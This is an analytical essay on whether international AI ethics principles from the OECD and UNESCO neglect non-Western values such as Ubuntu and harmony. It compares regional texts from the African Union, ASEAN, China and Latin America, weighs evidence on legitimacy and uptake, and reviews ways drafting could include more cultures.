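The table compares four texts: the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide for businesses and governments (2024), China's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), and the Santiago Declaration (*Declaración de Santiago*, 2023) from a summit of Latin American and Caribbean ministers.

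| Text | Shared with the OECD or UNESCO | Its own |
|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy | Inclusive growth, well-being, human rights, dignity, diversity, transparency | "Local First", "cultural renaissance", Ubuntu by name, reliance on the African Charter |
| ASEAN guide | Transparency, fairness, safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability, robustness | "Nutrition" and "happiness" as benefits that AI should pursue |
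| Beijing AI Principles | Privacy, dignity, autonomy, fairness, transparency, inclusion, care for the environment | "Harmony and Cooperation", "Optimizing Symbiosis" |
| Santiago Declaration | All ten UNESCO principles | Emphasis on the region's own needs and heritage |

The African Union's drafters want AI to promote "inclusive growth, sustainable development, well-being and cultural renaissance". They took the first three aims almost word for word from the OECD's first principle and added the last themselves.

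The strategy mentions Ubuntu twice but doesn't develop the idea. One mention is in brackets, as an example of the African values that ethical principles should respect, and the other is in a list with folklore, film and music. Ubuntu is not among the strategy's eight guiding principles. Yilma objects that "respecting" Ubuntu leaves unclear what anybody should do, and that the drafters treat AI as a threat to African values more than they use those values to define good AI. These objections seem fair, but he also concludes that no continental text refers to Ubuntu, even though he quotes a reference to it from this strategy.

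The strategy's reference to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights may matter more. The Charter is a binding treaty that includes rights of peoples and duties to family and society as well as individual rights. Human rights law therefore gives a communal ethic a firmer place in the strategy than philosophy does.

ASEAN's guide is the closest to the OECD's list. It cites the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and Singapore's framework, and Singapore led the work, according to *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, an entry in the database of ITU, a UN agency. Despite Singapore's part in the "Asian values" debate, the guide's advice on privacy tells companies to obtain individuals' consent or find another legal basis, and gives the family no role. The guide does call for AI decisions to fit "national and corporate values", but it leaves others to decide what the national values are.

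The OECD's database entry for the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* classifies the guide under OECD principles such as transparency and safety. Those categories leave out happiness and nutrition, which also appear in the guide.

China's text has the most distinctive vocabulary. It came out three days after the OECD adopted its Recommendation and two years before UNESCO adopted its own, so the drafters can't have copied the shared values from either finished text, though they may have used the same earlier guidelines. Under "Harmony and Cooperation", they call for cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". Yi Zeng, the lead drafter, described harmony in much the same way at the launch, according to China Daily (2019).

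A few weeks later, a national expert committee put "harmony and friendliness" first among its own principles. The committee meant that AI should serve the common well-being, promote "human-machine harmony" and respect human rights, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows. It also wanted to protect the individual's right to know and to choose.

In his 2020 slides, Zeng traced harmony to Confucian thought, where it begins with the self, the family and government, and compared it with Ubuntu and the Japanese idea of *wa*. Little of this is in the Beijing Principles, which don't mention the family. Most OECD governments could sign their clause on harmony without changing any policy. Evidently, a value can lose much of its meaning even within one country, when philosophy is turned into policy documents.

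*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* notes that in Latin America, the governments at Santiago emphasised Indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage. UNESCO's Recommendation covers both, so the difference is in emphasis, not values. A year later, the governments behind the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024) committed themselves to AI "focused on the human being", with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), the latest summit approved a plan whose main headings are governance, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, but not culture. Smart (2025) compared AI policies in several Latin American countries and found gaps in participation and in "epistemic rights", which concern people's standing as knowers.

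### Why governments seldom write in local values

Scholars have spent years asking for local values in AI ethics, but governments have mostly not written those values into policy. Several explanations are possible, and testing each one requires different evidence.

Some drafters seem to have modelled their strategies on existing ones. Mauritius used other countries' strategies as benchmarks. Ghana wrote its strategy with Smart Africa, a continental initiative whose own blueprint contained no ethical principles, and Ghana's strategy did not set out any either. Borrowed phrases and omissions shared with the original are signs of copying. Early drafts would show whether drafters ever included local values that were later removed.

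Donors and advisers may also have influenced the drafters. UNESCO gave technical support to the African Union and backed the Santiago and Santo Domingo summits, and Germany paid for Smart Africa's blueprint. But the African Union's strategy names Ubuntu even though UNESCO helped with it, so outside help does not always keep local values out. If donors were the main reason strategies omit local values, governments that paid for their own strategies should have included more of them than governments with foreign support.

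Trade is a plausible motive too. ASEAN's guide is meant to make AI rules compatible across borders, and Singapore wanted it to benefit the regional economy. InvestChile, the agency that promotes foreign investment in Chile, advertised the Santiago Declaration in *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*. If trade is the motive, local values should be rare in documents that investors read but more common in, for example, guidance for village clinics. Yilma's sample can't test this well because he could use only strategies in English. Egypt's official language is Arabic and Benin's is French, so their English versions were presumably for foreigners. Comparing the language versions would be an easy first test.

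Or the governments may agree with the international principles. Egypt chose to adhere to the OECD's principles, and its charter notes that Egypt was the first Arab or African country to do so. If the governments do agree, scholars who call for Ubuntu may speak for fewer people than they think. Surveys could test this by asking people to choose between solidarity and individual privacy. It would also help to know whether governments enforce the principles when doing so goes against their own interests.

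The last possibility is that drafters did not ask enough people. Digital ministries led the work in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda, and Yilma suspects that teams including ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics. The African Union said it had consulted a wide array of stakeholders, though the contributors it thanks in the strategy are mostly officials of African and international organisations. Published submissions would help show whether people asked for local values. If they did and the drafters left those values out, the problem lay in the drafting. If nobody asked, either the drafters consulted the wrong people or there was little demand.

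The documentary evidence so far best supports the explanation that the wording came from templates, but that doesn't explain why officials kept it. A ministry might copy a principle because it agrees with it, is in a hurry or hopes to please a lender.

Copied wording does not prove that a principle kept its meaning. If the experts whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed are right, officials in Accra and Paris could adopt the same sentence on privacy and understand it differently. Strategies are too general to show such differences, but legal decisions might. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* counts about 38 African countries with data protection laws that cover automated processing. Suppose a Ghanaian family complains about a file that names only their daughter but reveals an illness they all share. To decide whether the family may bring the complaint, the regulator will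 have to say whose privacy the law protects.

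## Do cultural omissions weaken legitimacy and uptake?

If that regulator decides that the family has no claim, the family may ask why it should accept a rule that leaves it out. Many critics of the international principles claim more broadly that when a text omits a society's values, the society's people have less reason to accept it (a loss of legitimacy) and its government is less likely to use it (a loss of uptake). A text can lose legitimacy without losing uptake, since governments often use rules that their citizens had no part in making and might dislike.

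### Participation, procedure and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people accept a rule. They may have had a say in it, which he called input legitimacy, or it may solve their problems, which he called output legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of the European Union, added a third, the quality of the process in between, which she called throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether the people running the process work openly, answer for what they do and listen to those affected.

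Both were writing mainly about the EU, which makes binding law. For soft law, a government's consent can partly replace participation. Peru had nobody in the OECD expert group but chose to sign the principles, so its government can hardly say that anyone imposed them. However, Peruvians affected by AI, such as a loan applicant rejected by an algorithm, did not give that consent themselves.

The scores below are judgements, based on the drafting records.

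| Source of legitimacy | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Weak outside the membership. Business, unions and civil society had seats, but whole regions had none. | Fair. Experts came from every region, the public could comment and 102 governments negotiated. Nearly half the members stayed away, and only states could vote. |
| Fair procedure | Fair. The OECD named its experts and gave reasons for its 2024 changes, but it made no public call for comments and published only a digest of governments' replies. | Fair to good. Anyone can compare the drafts and read who objected. The secretariat's rewriting in early 2021 is obscure, and the later rules protected the draft it produced. |
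| Good results | Unproven. Lawmakers use its definition of AI, but that doesn't show that anyone is better treated. | Unproven. UNESCO has helped many governments, but the effect on the public is unknown. |

UNESCO does better on participation and somewhat better on procedure. Uptake is not a result in Scharpf's sense, because a parliament can copy a principle into law without protecting anyone, so neither organisation gets a score for results.

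The complaint that an omission weakens a text's legitimacy is strongest when the omission results from excluding people from the drafting. An omission alone does not show that participation or procedure was flawed. If delegates from every region had discussed harmony and voted to leave it out, the text would still be legitimate in both respects. The OECD's experts could not defend the omission of Ubuntu this way, because no government in sub-Saharan Africa had sent anyone who might have raised it.

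Omissions can also make results worse, even when the drafting was fair. A privacy rule that covers only individuals does not help a village that a medical study has stigmatised, even if its government voted for the rule.

### Signing

When ministers revised the OECD principles in May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, now including the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. According to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), it is one of ten adherents from outside the OECD's 38 members. That makes 48 in total, although the OECD still gives 47 on its overview page.

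UNESCO's members adopted its text together, so it needed no separate signatures. In the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, credited "all 194 member states" with the unanimous decision. That total includes the United States, which had no vote in 2021 because it rejoined UNESCO only in 2023.

The G20's leaders "welcomed" principles drawn from the OECD text, which is weaker than signing them but still put five governments that had no part in the experts' work on record as approving the result. One was China, which had not signed the OECD text, as Agence Europe noted in May 2019.

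### Citing

The 2024 report to the OECD's Council, in which the OECD assesses its own instrument, gives the fullest account of how governments use the OECD principles. It summarises replies only from adherents, so it would leave out a government that found the principles foreign and stayed away.

References to the principles are common within that group. The OECD reports that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye draw on them in national strategies, and that Denmark and Ireland use them in public-sector guidelines. Mexico referred to them in its advice on personal data. Some adherents gave no example of publicising the principles.

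References do not always show who influenced whom. The OECD also counts discussions in Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI as a use of its principles. The council may well have discussed the OECD text, but Japan had also presented its own principles to the OECD's experts, so it probably had some influence on the OECD.

The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* says governments had reported over 1,000 initiatives that "follow" the principles by May 2023. This is the largest figure but the least informative, because the OECD asks governments to report their AI policies in general and then groups them under its own headings. One of its examples is an Australian scholarship programme for doctoral students in AI, which any government that wanted an AI industry might fund, whether or not it had read the principles.

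Ramos wrote that UNESCO's Recommendation was guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. She was then a candidate for director-general, so she had an interest in reporting a high number.

### Legislating

The OECD's influence on law is easier to establish. The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted its updated definition of an AI system. The Act turned this soft-law definition into binding law in all 27 EU countries, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which were not among the original signatories. Elsewhere, some of the use the OECD reports is in guidance rather than statutes.

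These lawmakers borrowed a definition of an AI system as software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition does not settle whether a family has a say over medical data, so its spread is poor evidence that anyone has accepted the OECD's view of the individual.

Governments can also legislate for similar values without signing. Nigeria is not an adherent, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes a 2023 Nigerian bill that covers human rights, transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. The bill has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth, which are both in the OECD's first principle. Lawmakers consolidated it with three others, and the four bills passed their second reading in December 2024.

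UNESCO counted 60 member states that it helped in 2024 to bring the Recommendation into national legislation and policies. The total does not separate law from policy, so it is unclear how many of these states changed a law.

### Practising

How the principles are put into practice matters most to the woman with the loan app, but it has been studied least. In February 2026, the OECD published an index that tracks how governments carry out its Recommendation (OECD, 2026). The index concentrates on the five policy recommendations, such as investing in research and training workers, rather than the five values. A country could therefore score well even if its banks refused to explain any of their decisions.

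UNESCO's main tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which it launched in December 2022 at its members' request. Saudi Arabia has completed an assessment. India launched its report in February 2026, after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). An assessment describes how well prepared a country is and can lead to better practice, but completing one is not evidence that, for example, a hospital treats its patients differently.

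### How the narrower group's text spread

This record fits poorly with the claim that cultural omissions seriously reduce uptake. The OECD's experts came from a narrower group of countries than UNESCO's, yet the G20 took up their principles within weeks, and European lawmakers later made part of the text binding. UNESCO consulted far more widely, included more of the missing values and has the larger formal membership, but there is less sign of its wording in binding law. Several things can explain this difference even if nobody preferred the OECD's values.

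The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI when many ministries were writing their first AI strategies and needed something to cite. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation 30 months later.

It also offered a definition. Legislators have to specify which software a law covers, and a company that sells the same product in Paris and Tokyo saves trouble if both places use the same definition. UNESCO's drafters declined to fix a single definition because changes in technology would make it outdated, which was reasonable for an ethical text but left legislators with little to copy.

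Trade gave governments another reason to use common wording. Several adherents told the OECD that they valued the principles for helping them align their rules with other countries' rules. AI also entered trade policy directly through a digital economy agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, which includes promoting safe and responsible AI. Korea agreed in 2023 to join it.

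Finally, some governments had to endorse the principles to join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which brings countries and experts together for joint projects. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a country that applied had to confirm that it endorsed the values in the OECD Recommendation, either by adhering to the Recommendation or by endorsing the same principles in an annex. The members could review a country's conduct against those values and expel it by a two-thirds vote. Experts who put themselves forward also had to confirm their support.

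The partnership's terms directed it to carry out the OECD's principles, not to develop new high-level norms. A philosopher who thought the OECD had misunderstood autonomy would have had to endorse its values before joining, and would then have had no forum there for changing them. The partnership promised to recruit from under-represented regions and reserved a seat on its steering committee for a developing country. These measures gave newcomers a say over projects, but the values were already settled.

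India, Senegal and Serbia belong to the partnership, although none of them was on the OECD's list of adherents at the end of 2023. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and joined the partnership the following February, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported. That order is consistent with countries endorsing the text to gain membership, but does not prove that they do. Malta, which joined in the same month and brought the partnership to 46 members by the OECD's count, had adhered more than two years earlier.

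### Compliance on paper

Critics can reply that most of this uptake requires very little of a government. Saudi Arabia is again the clearest case. It is an absolute monarchy whose Basic Law makes the Quran and the Prophet's tradition its constitution, yet it has signed a text that calls for respect for "democratic values" and never mentions religion. Either the omission did not matter to the Saudi government or signing did not commit it to much.

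A remark by Abdullah Alghamdi, head of the Saudi data and AI authority, which represented the country when it joined, supports the second explanation. At a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026, he said that countries should share common principles but tailor their policies to national priorities and "cultural contexts", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Many pluralists would say the same, but a government that plans to tailor its own policies has little reason to fight over the wording of the shared principles.

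The reply is persuasive about signatures and most citations, but not about the AI Act, which regulators can enforce. Nor does it show that culture keeps the principles from being put into practice. Adherents told the OECD that the obstacles were abstract wording, a lack of expertise and a lack of money. None of these is cultural, although delegates to a working party on AI governance may not be the most likely people to report a cultural obstacle.

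The reply also applies to UNESCO, whose members could approve the ban on social scoring without changing anything. Approving solidarity and cultural diversity may not have required much of them either, since adding a value to a text does not make anyone act on it.

### Resistance from powerful states

A government can participate fully in writing international principles and still turn against the organisation behind them or a similar text from elsewhere. The United States had one of the two largest delegations in the OECD expert group and announced its approval of the principles on the day they were adopted (Alexander, *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, 2019). Its relations with UNESCO have been much worse. It announced in July 2025, two years after rejoining, that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

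The State Department objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member, to what it considered divisive social and cultural causes, and to UNESCO's attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The last objection is odd given the American record at the OECD, since the preamble to the OECD principles cites the same goals. These objections seem to be about the organisation and its politics more than about any value in the AI text. Still, the withdrawal removes from UNESCO the government with the most power over many of the leading AI companies, and even the fairest drafting in 2020 would not have prevented that. A text with more cultural content might even have given Washington another reason to object.

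Excluded countries have been less confrontational. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* objects that frameworks such as the OECD principles are gaining momentum without most of the countries it calls the Global Majority. It presents the African Union's strategy, which emphasizes the continent's own risks and capacities, as a different approach. But the African Union did not reject the OECD's values, and its drafters reused some of the wording.

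Governments that do push back tend to talk about control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that over half of newly adopted national AI strategies came from developing countries publishing one for the first time, and that "AI sovereignty" had become a central theme of recent national laws and strategies. India, Indonesia and South Africa had shown the same priority when they refused the G20 declaration on data flows. Governments that want their own data centres may also want their own ethical principles, but so far the demand for data centres is much easier to find in the documents.

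### Separating culture from wealth

Governments have signed the OECD text and borrowed its definition despite its cultural omissions. The claim that these omissions weaken the principles in practice is plausible but unproven, and the obvious comparisons cannot test it.

Of the 1,020 initiatives in the OECD's database in January 2024, 850 were reported by the EU and the 46 other adherents to the OECD's AI principles. That is about 18 each, compared with about seven for each of the other 23 jurisdictions. But most adherents are rich countries with large civil services, and they would probably have more AI policies than the others even without the principles. UNESCO gives differences in government capacity as a reason for creating its readiness assessment.

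Rich countries outside the West would help separate the effects of culture from those of wealth, but there are few of them. Japan and Korea have both used the principles, but they also helped write them. Saudi Arabia is rich, had no delegate in the expert group and has a public religion that the text ignores. It took six years to sign, perhaps because the omission deterred it, or only because it did not consider signing urgent.

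A better test would compare different principles within the same country, because a ministry has the same budget and much the same staff whichever principle it applies. Suppose researchers measure the share of public hospitals in countries A and B that follow each of two rules. The first rule is to tell patients when a doctor has used AI, which people in both countries find natural. The second is to ask each patient alone for consent to share data, which conflicts with family decision-making in country A but not in country B.

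| | Tell patients about AI | Ask each patient alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (poorer, families decide) | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Country B (richer, individuals decide) | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

Country A does worse on both rules, which may only reflect its poverty. The consent rule is also harder to follow everywhere. Subtracting one gap from the other removes both effects and leaves 15 points that might be due to culture. In symbols, if *U* is the uptake of rule *p* in country *c*, the assumption is that

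*U*(*c*, *p*) = *capacity*(*c*) + *difficulty*(*p*) − *β* × *mismatch*(*c*, *p*).

Here the mismatch is 1 where the rule conflicts with local values and 0 elsewhere. The subtraction cancels out capacity and difficulty, so *β*, the effect of culture, is 15 points.

The weak point is the assumption that poverty holds back both rules equally. If private consent interviews require more nurses than a printed notice, the poorer country will fall further behind on consent for reasons unrelated to families. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing rules that cost about the same, or countries with similar incomes. They should also ask local people which rules fit their values before looking at the results, or they will be tempted to find a mismatch wherever uptake is low.

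Some data on capacity exists. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments from 2024 to 2026, but UNDP did these partly in response to government demand, so the countries are not a random sample. For uptake, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rated 75 countries in 2022, taking into account their implementation of the UNESCO text. As its title suggests, it measures countries against democratic values, so researchers would have to check its scores for cultural bias before using them to test for that bias. The test also needs separate ratings for each principle, based on what hospitals or banks do, and none of these sources provides them.

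An experiment within one country would give a cleaner answer. A health ministry could ask a foreign panel and a local panel to each write two versions of its guidance on patient data, one mentioning only the individual's consent and the other adding the family's interest. The ministry would then assign the four texts to clinics at random, tell each clinic who had written its text, and check a year later which ones the staff were using. To measure legitimacy as patients see it, the ministry could ask them whether they would accept a decision that went against them under those rules. If staff used the family versions more, whichever panel wrote them, the omission was the problem. If they used the local panel's versions more, whatever those said, critics should worry less about missing values and more about who drafts the guidance.

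## How could drafting take in more cultures?

Drafters who suspect their group is too narrow can choose from several methods, and negotiators elsewhere have tried nearly all of them. These methods usually bring in more people or more comments, but whether they change the text is much less certain.

### Seats by region

An organisation can reserve places on the drafting body for each part of the world, as UNESCO did with its 24 experts. The United Nations has since done something similar for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews research for governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel at 40 members, with geographical and gender balance and no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a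 developing country. The Assembly appointed the members from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the panel's 40 members by country. Twelve are from Europe, 12 from Asia and the Middle East, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and Canada, and one from Australia. Eleven of the 40 are from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South America, the regions whose governments had nobody in the OECD's expert group.

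The OECD published its experts' employers but not their nationalities, and the UN did the reverse. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, has taught at Princeton, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, has taught at Dalhousie University in Canada. Both may know their home countries very well, but the country names on the list don't show whether they do.

The UN had considered asking for cultural diversity directly. The idea appeared in its *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised two consultations with governments and one with other stakeholders. It no longer appeared in the second revision, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which negotiators issued in June.

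| Version, 2025 | Diversity sought among members | Limit on similar members |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Geographical, gender, cultural and linguistic | None |
| Second revision, 4 June | Geographic and gender | None |
| Third revision | Geographic and gender | Two per nationality |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Geographic and gender, with candidates from developing countries | Two per affiliation |
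| Final resolution, 26 August | As in July | Two per nationality or affiliation |

The drafts don't explain the loss. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the June version had fewer details in general, so negotiators may have been shortening the text. Another possible reason is that nationality is much easier to check than culture.

Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warns that the limit of two could keep out some of the best candidates. Members' influence also depends on the panel's mandate. They include Mark Coeckelbergh, who has argued for a global ethics built through dialogue, but the Assembly asked them to assess evidence without prescribing policy. They have warned that AI may make cultures more alike, but they can't add values to any set of principles.

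### Consultations and languages

Regional consultations reach people who will never sit on a panel, though UNESCO's published totals from 2020 don't show which comments influenced the text. Online consultations also favour people who already have good internet access. One expert interviewed for *Lost in Translation* made a similar complaint about technology companies, saying they prefer communities with smartphones, electricity and fast internet.

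The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual consultation, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its official topics include AI's cultural and linguistic implications. Governments and other interested groups can take part, but for at most two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and draft the summary.

Wording will matter more in 2027, when the next co-chairs consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The co-chairs must take other contributions into account, but only governments will negotiate. The February 2025 paper called for "active measures" to help developing countries take part. The final resolution merely encourages donors to pay for travel, so a small organisation in Lusaka may need a sponsor to attend.

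Drafting in several languages can expose a disagreement before anyone signs. The OECD's fifth principle is "accountability" in English and *responsabilité* in French, a word that also covers responsibility and liability. Canada's federal drafters write the English and French versions of a bill side by side, so neither is a translation. This requires more staff, but the drafters can still change the English if writing the French reveals an ambiguity. UNESCO's experts, by contrast, wrote their first version in English only.

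The UN's February paper promised the panel's publications in all six official UN languages. The resolution contains no such promise, though the UN may translate them anyway. Even six languages would leave out Hindi, Swahili and Portuguese.

### Indigenous peoples' own institutions

The International Labour Organization's 1989 convention on Indigenous peoples requires governments that ratify it to consult these peoples through their representative institutions. This prevents a ministry from consulting only one elder who is likely to agree with it, at least if the ministry accepts the people's own view of who represents them.

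The most ambitious attempt to apply this idea to an international text is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. From the 1980s, a UN working group let Indigenous organisations speak even if they had no formal UN status. Indigenous representatives pressed for a right to self-determination, which is now Article 3. African governments also won late changes protecting the territorial integrity of states. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 2007, after more than twenty years of work, by 144 votes to four. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it.

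Drafters of AI principles can't wait twenty years, since the OECD needed to revise its principles after five. But much of the delay comes from setting up a representative body and agreeing on its role. Indigenous peoples could have a standing committee at the OECD, as trade unions do. It would cost money every year, even when there was nothing to draft, but it would be ready when the OECD next revises the principles.

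### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, gives them time and expert advice, and asks for recommendations. The Global Assembly of 2021 did this for climate change, with 100 people from around the world and interpreters. It presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but governments had no duty to respond, and it is hard to find any wording in the summit's agreement that changed because of it. Belgium held a national assembly on AI in 2024 with 60 randomly chosen residents.

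Assemblies can include people governments rarely pick, such as a daughter who disagrees with the elders about privacy, but they represent individuals better than cultures. If 100 seats are allocated by world population, a people of one million can expect a seat in about one of every eighty assemblies. Organisers could reserve seats for small peoples, but someone would have to decide which peoples qualify.

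### The IEEE's chapter on ethical traditions

The engineering body IEEE gave other traditions their own chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design*, which it published in drafts from 2016 and as a first edition in 2019. In that chapter, a committee on classical ethics criticised the Western monopoly on ethics and considered how Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ideas might apply to the design of autonomous systems. The chapter was unusually early and specific, but engineers could skip it and go straight to those on transparency or law. It also did not satisfy the Indigenous group led by Lewis.

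The chapter may have influenced IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. Under this standard, a project team identifies the values at stake by asking about consequences, character and duty, which correspond to three Western ethical theories. The team can also draw on an ethical tradition from the place where people will use the system. This is close to what the committee wanted, though the Western theories remain the default.

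The timing makes the link uncertain. IEEE started work on the standard in 2016, before the chapter first appeared in the December 2017 draft. The two projects belonged to the same initiative and could have influenced each other, or the working group may have reached the idea independently. The group's comment files could settle the question if they show that someone cited the chapter as a reason to change a clause.

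IEEE has a clearer example of people from a culture helping to write the rules. Indigenous data specialists worked on its recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. The practice covers a much narrower subject than the chapter, but it gives engineers instructions they can follow.

### Reservations and regional annexes

Treaties often let a government join while rejecting a particular clause. These reservations make disagreement visible, but they are also the easiest way for governments to cite culture as a reason to deny rights. When Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it declared that it had no obligation to observe any term that contradicted Islamic law. Several European governments objected that such a general reservation left its commitments unclear. Saudi women who interpreted Islamic law differently could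 not file their own reservations.

Soft law is not legally binding, so a reservation to it has less legal effect than a reservation to a treaty and serves mainly to inform. Organisations could therefore require each reservation to identify a paragraph, explain the local reading and name the people the government consulted. This would make the document longer and less tidy.

The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its preliminary report includes a disclaimer that the members broadly agree but don't have to endorse every point. The disclaimer doesn't identify who disagreed or on which points.

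Another option is a common core with regional annexes. The 1994 UN convention on desertification has this structure, with annexes for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and parts of Europe. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO has tried it for AI.

The best evidence that drafting might take in more cultures comes from *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025). The paper analysed 327 documents from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), using a language model for the first round of coding and checking quotations by hand. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes but pursued them differently. To deal with biased algorithms, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules and products, while the African Union wants datasets that reflect African cultural identity. The paper calls this "functional equivalence"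 and advises governments to start from shared problems instead of abstract principles.

Most of the ten themes are topics, such as the digital economy and gender equality, so agreeing on them doesn't require agreeing on values. Some of the differences look like conflicts. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data while APEC promotes its flow across borders, and a rule that keeps a hospital's records in the country conflicts with one that lets them leave. Annexes would suit cases where two methods serve the same end, such as different ways of explaining a decision to workers without formal employment, who number 117 million in ASEAN countries.

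Regions are also poor substitutes for cultures. The *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), which an Islamic intergovernmental organisation and the Saudi AI authority launched in September 2024, groups countries by religion instead. Whether countries are grouped by region or by religion, governments write the annex. The annex needs a clause giving the core priority, as UNESCO gives human rights priority over custom, or it could become a collection of exemptions.

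### Riyadh and Manchester

Governments have kept more control over two other initiatives of 2026. On 15 September, a ministerial session at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh adopted a declaration. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, a Riyadh research centre on AI ethics, issued it jointly. The leaders of the Saudi AI authority and ICAIRE's board chaired the closed session with a senior UNESCO official, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026).

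It is unclear who did the drafting or whether anyone who wasn't present saw a draft. Before the forum, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* described participants representing 194 countries. allAfrica reported about 60 ministers and international representatives.

The declaration's signatories want UNESCO to help countries write strategies that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. They also call for intercultural dialogue and for attention to the needs and participation of developing countries, "notably in Africa". But they don't specify what a strategy should do differently because of culture, and hardly any government would object to AI that serves well-being and the common good.

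Broad agreement often produces sentences like these, though it doesn't have to. Governments can vote instead, and a vote can preserve a demanding clause, as it did in the declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights. But the outvoted governments may ignore the text, and they may be the ones whose conduct it was meant to change.

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI does good. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to call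 OpenAI's. The announcement mentions neither a public consultation nor cultural context.

That may matter less here than it would for a text on privacy, because people in very different cultures want to be able to stop a dangerous machine. Still, the first guardrail is that AI "does what we want", and "we" could mean the user, the family, the company or the state. Britain will have to negotiate such points under pressure. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, lobbying by technology companies and a tight timetable. Spending a week asking other G20 countries how they read "we" would be a small delay, even if delegates think they have no time to consult philosophers.

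### A check for any new text

A consultation is better judged by whether a reader can trace a contribution to a changed sentence than by the number of participants, which organisers like to report. To do this, the reader needs the contribution, the drafts before and after it, and the drafters' reason for the change. A rejected proposal also meets this standard if the drafters explain the rejection. In the United States, federal agencies already have to answer significant comments when they issue most binding rules.

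| Text | Contributions | Drafts | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD revision, 2024 | Digest of governments' replies | Old and new wording | For nearly every change |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Totals, and some published submissions | Several | For the disputes in the rapporteur's report |
| UN resolution on the panel, 2025 | Summary without names | Several | None in the drafts |
| Riyadh declaration, 2026 | None apparent | Final text only | None apparent |

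Anyone can compare the drafts of the UN resolution and see that cultural diversity was removed from the criteria and developing countries were added, but the drafts don't show who asked for either change.

The check also helps test claims of influence. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel to an earlier UN advisory body and that this "informed" its recommendations. The submission is public, and the body did recommend a panel. But France and Canada had announced plans for an international panel on AI in 2018, so the match doesn't show whose proposal persuaded the advisers. A draft with a note citing the submission would be evidence that the advisers had drawn on it.

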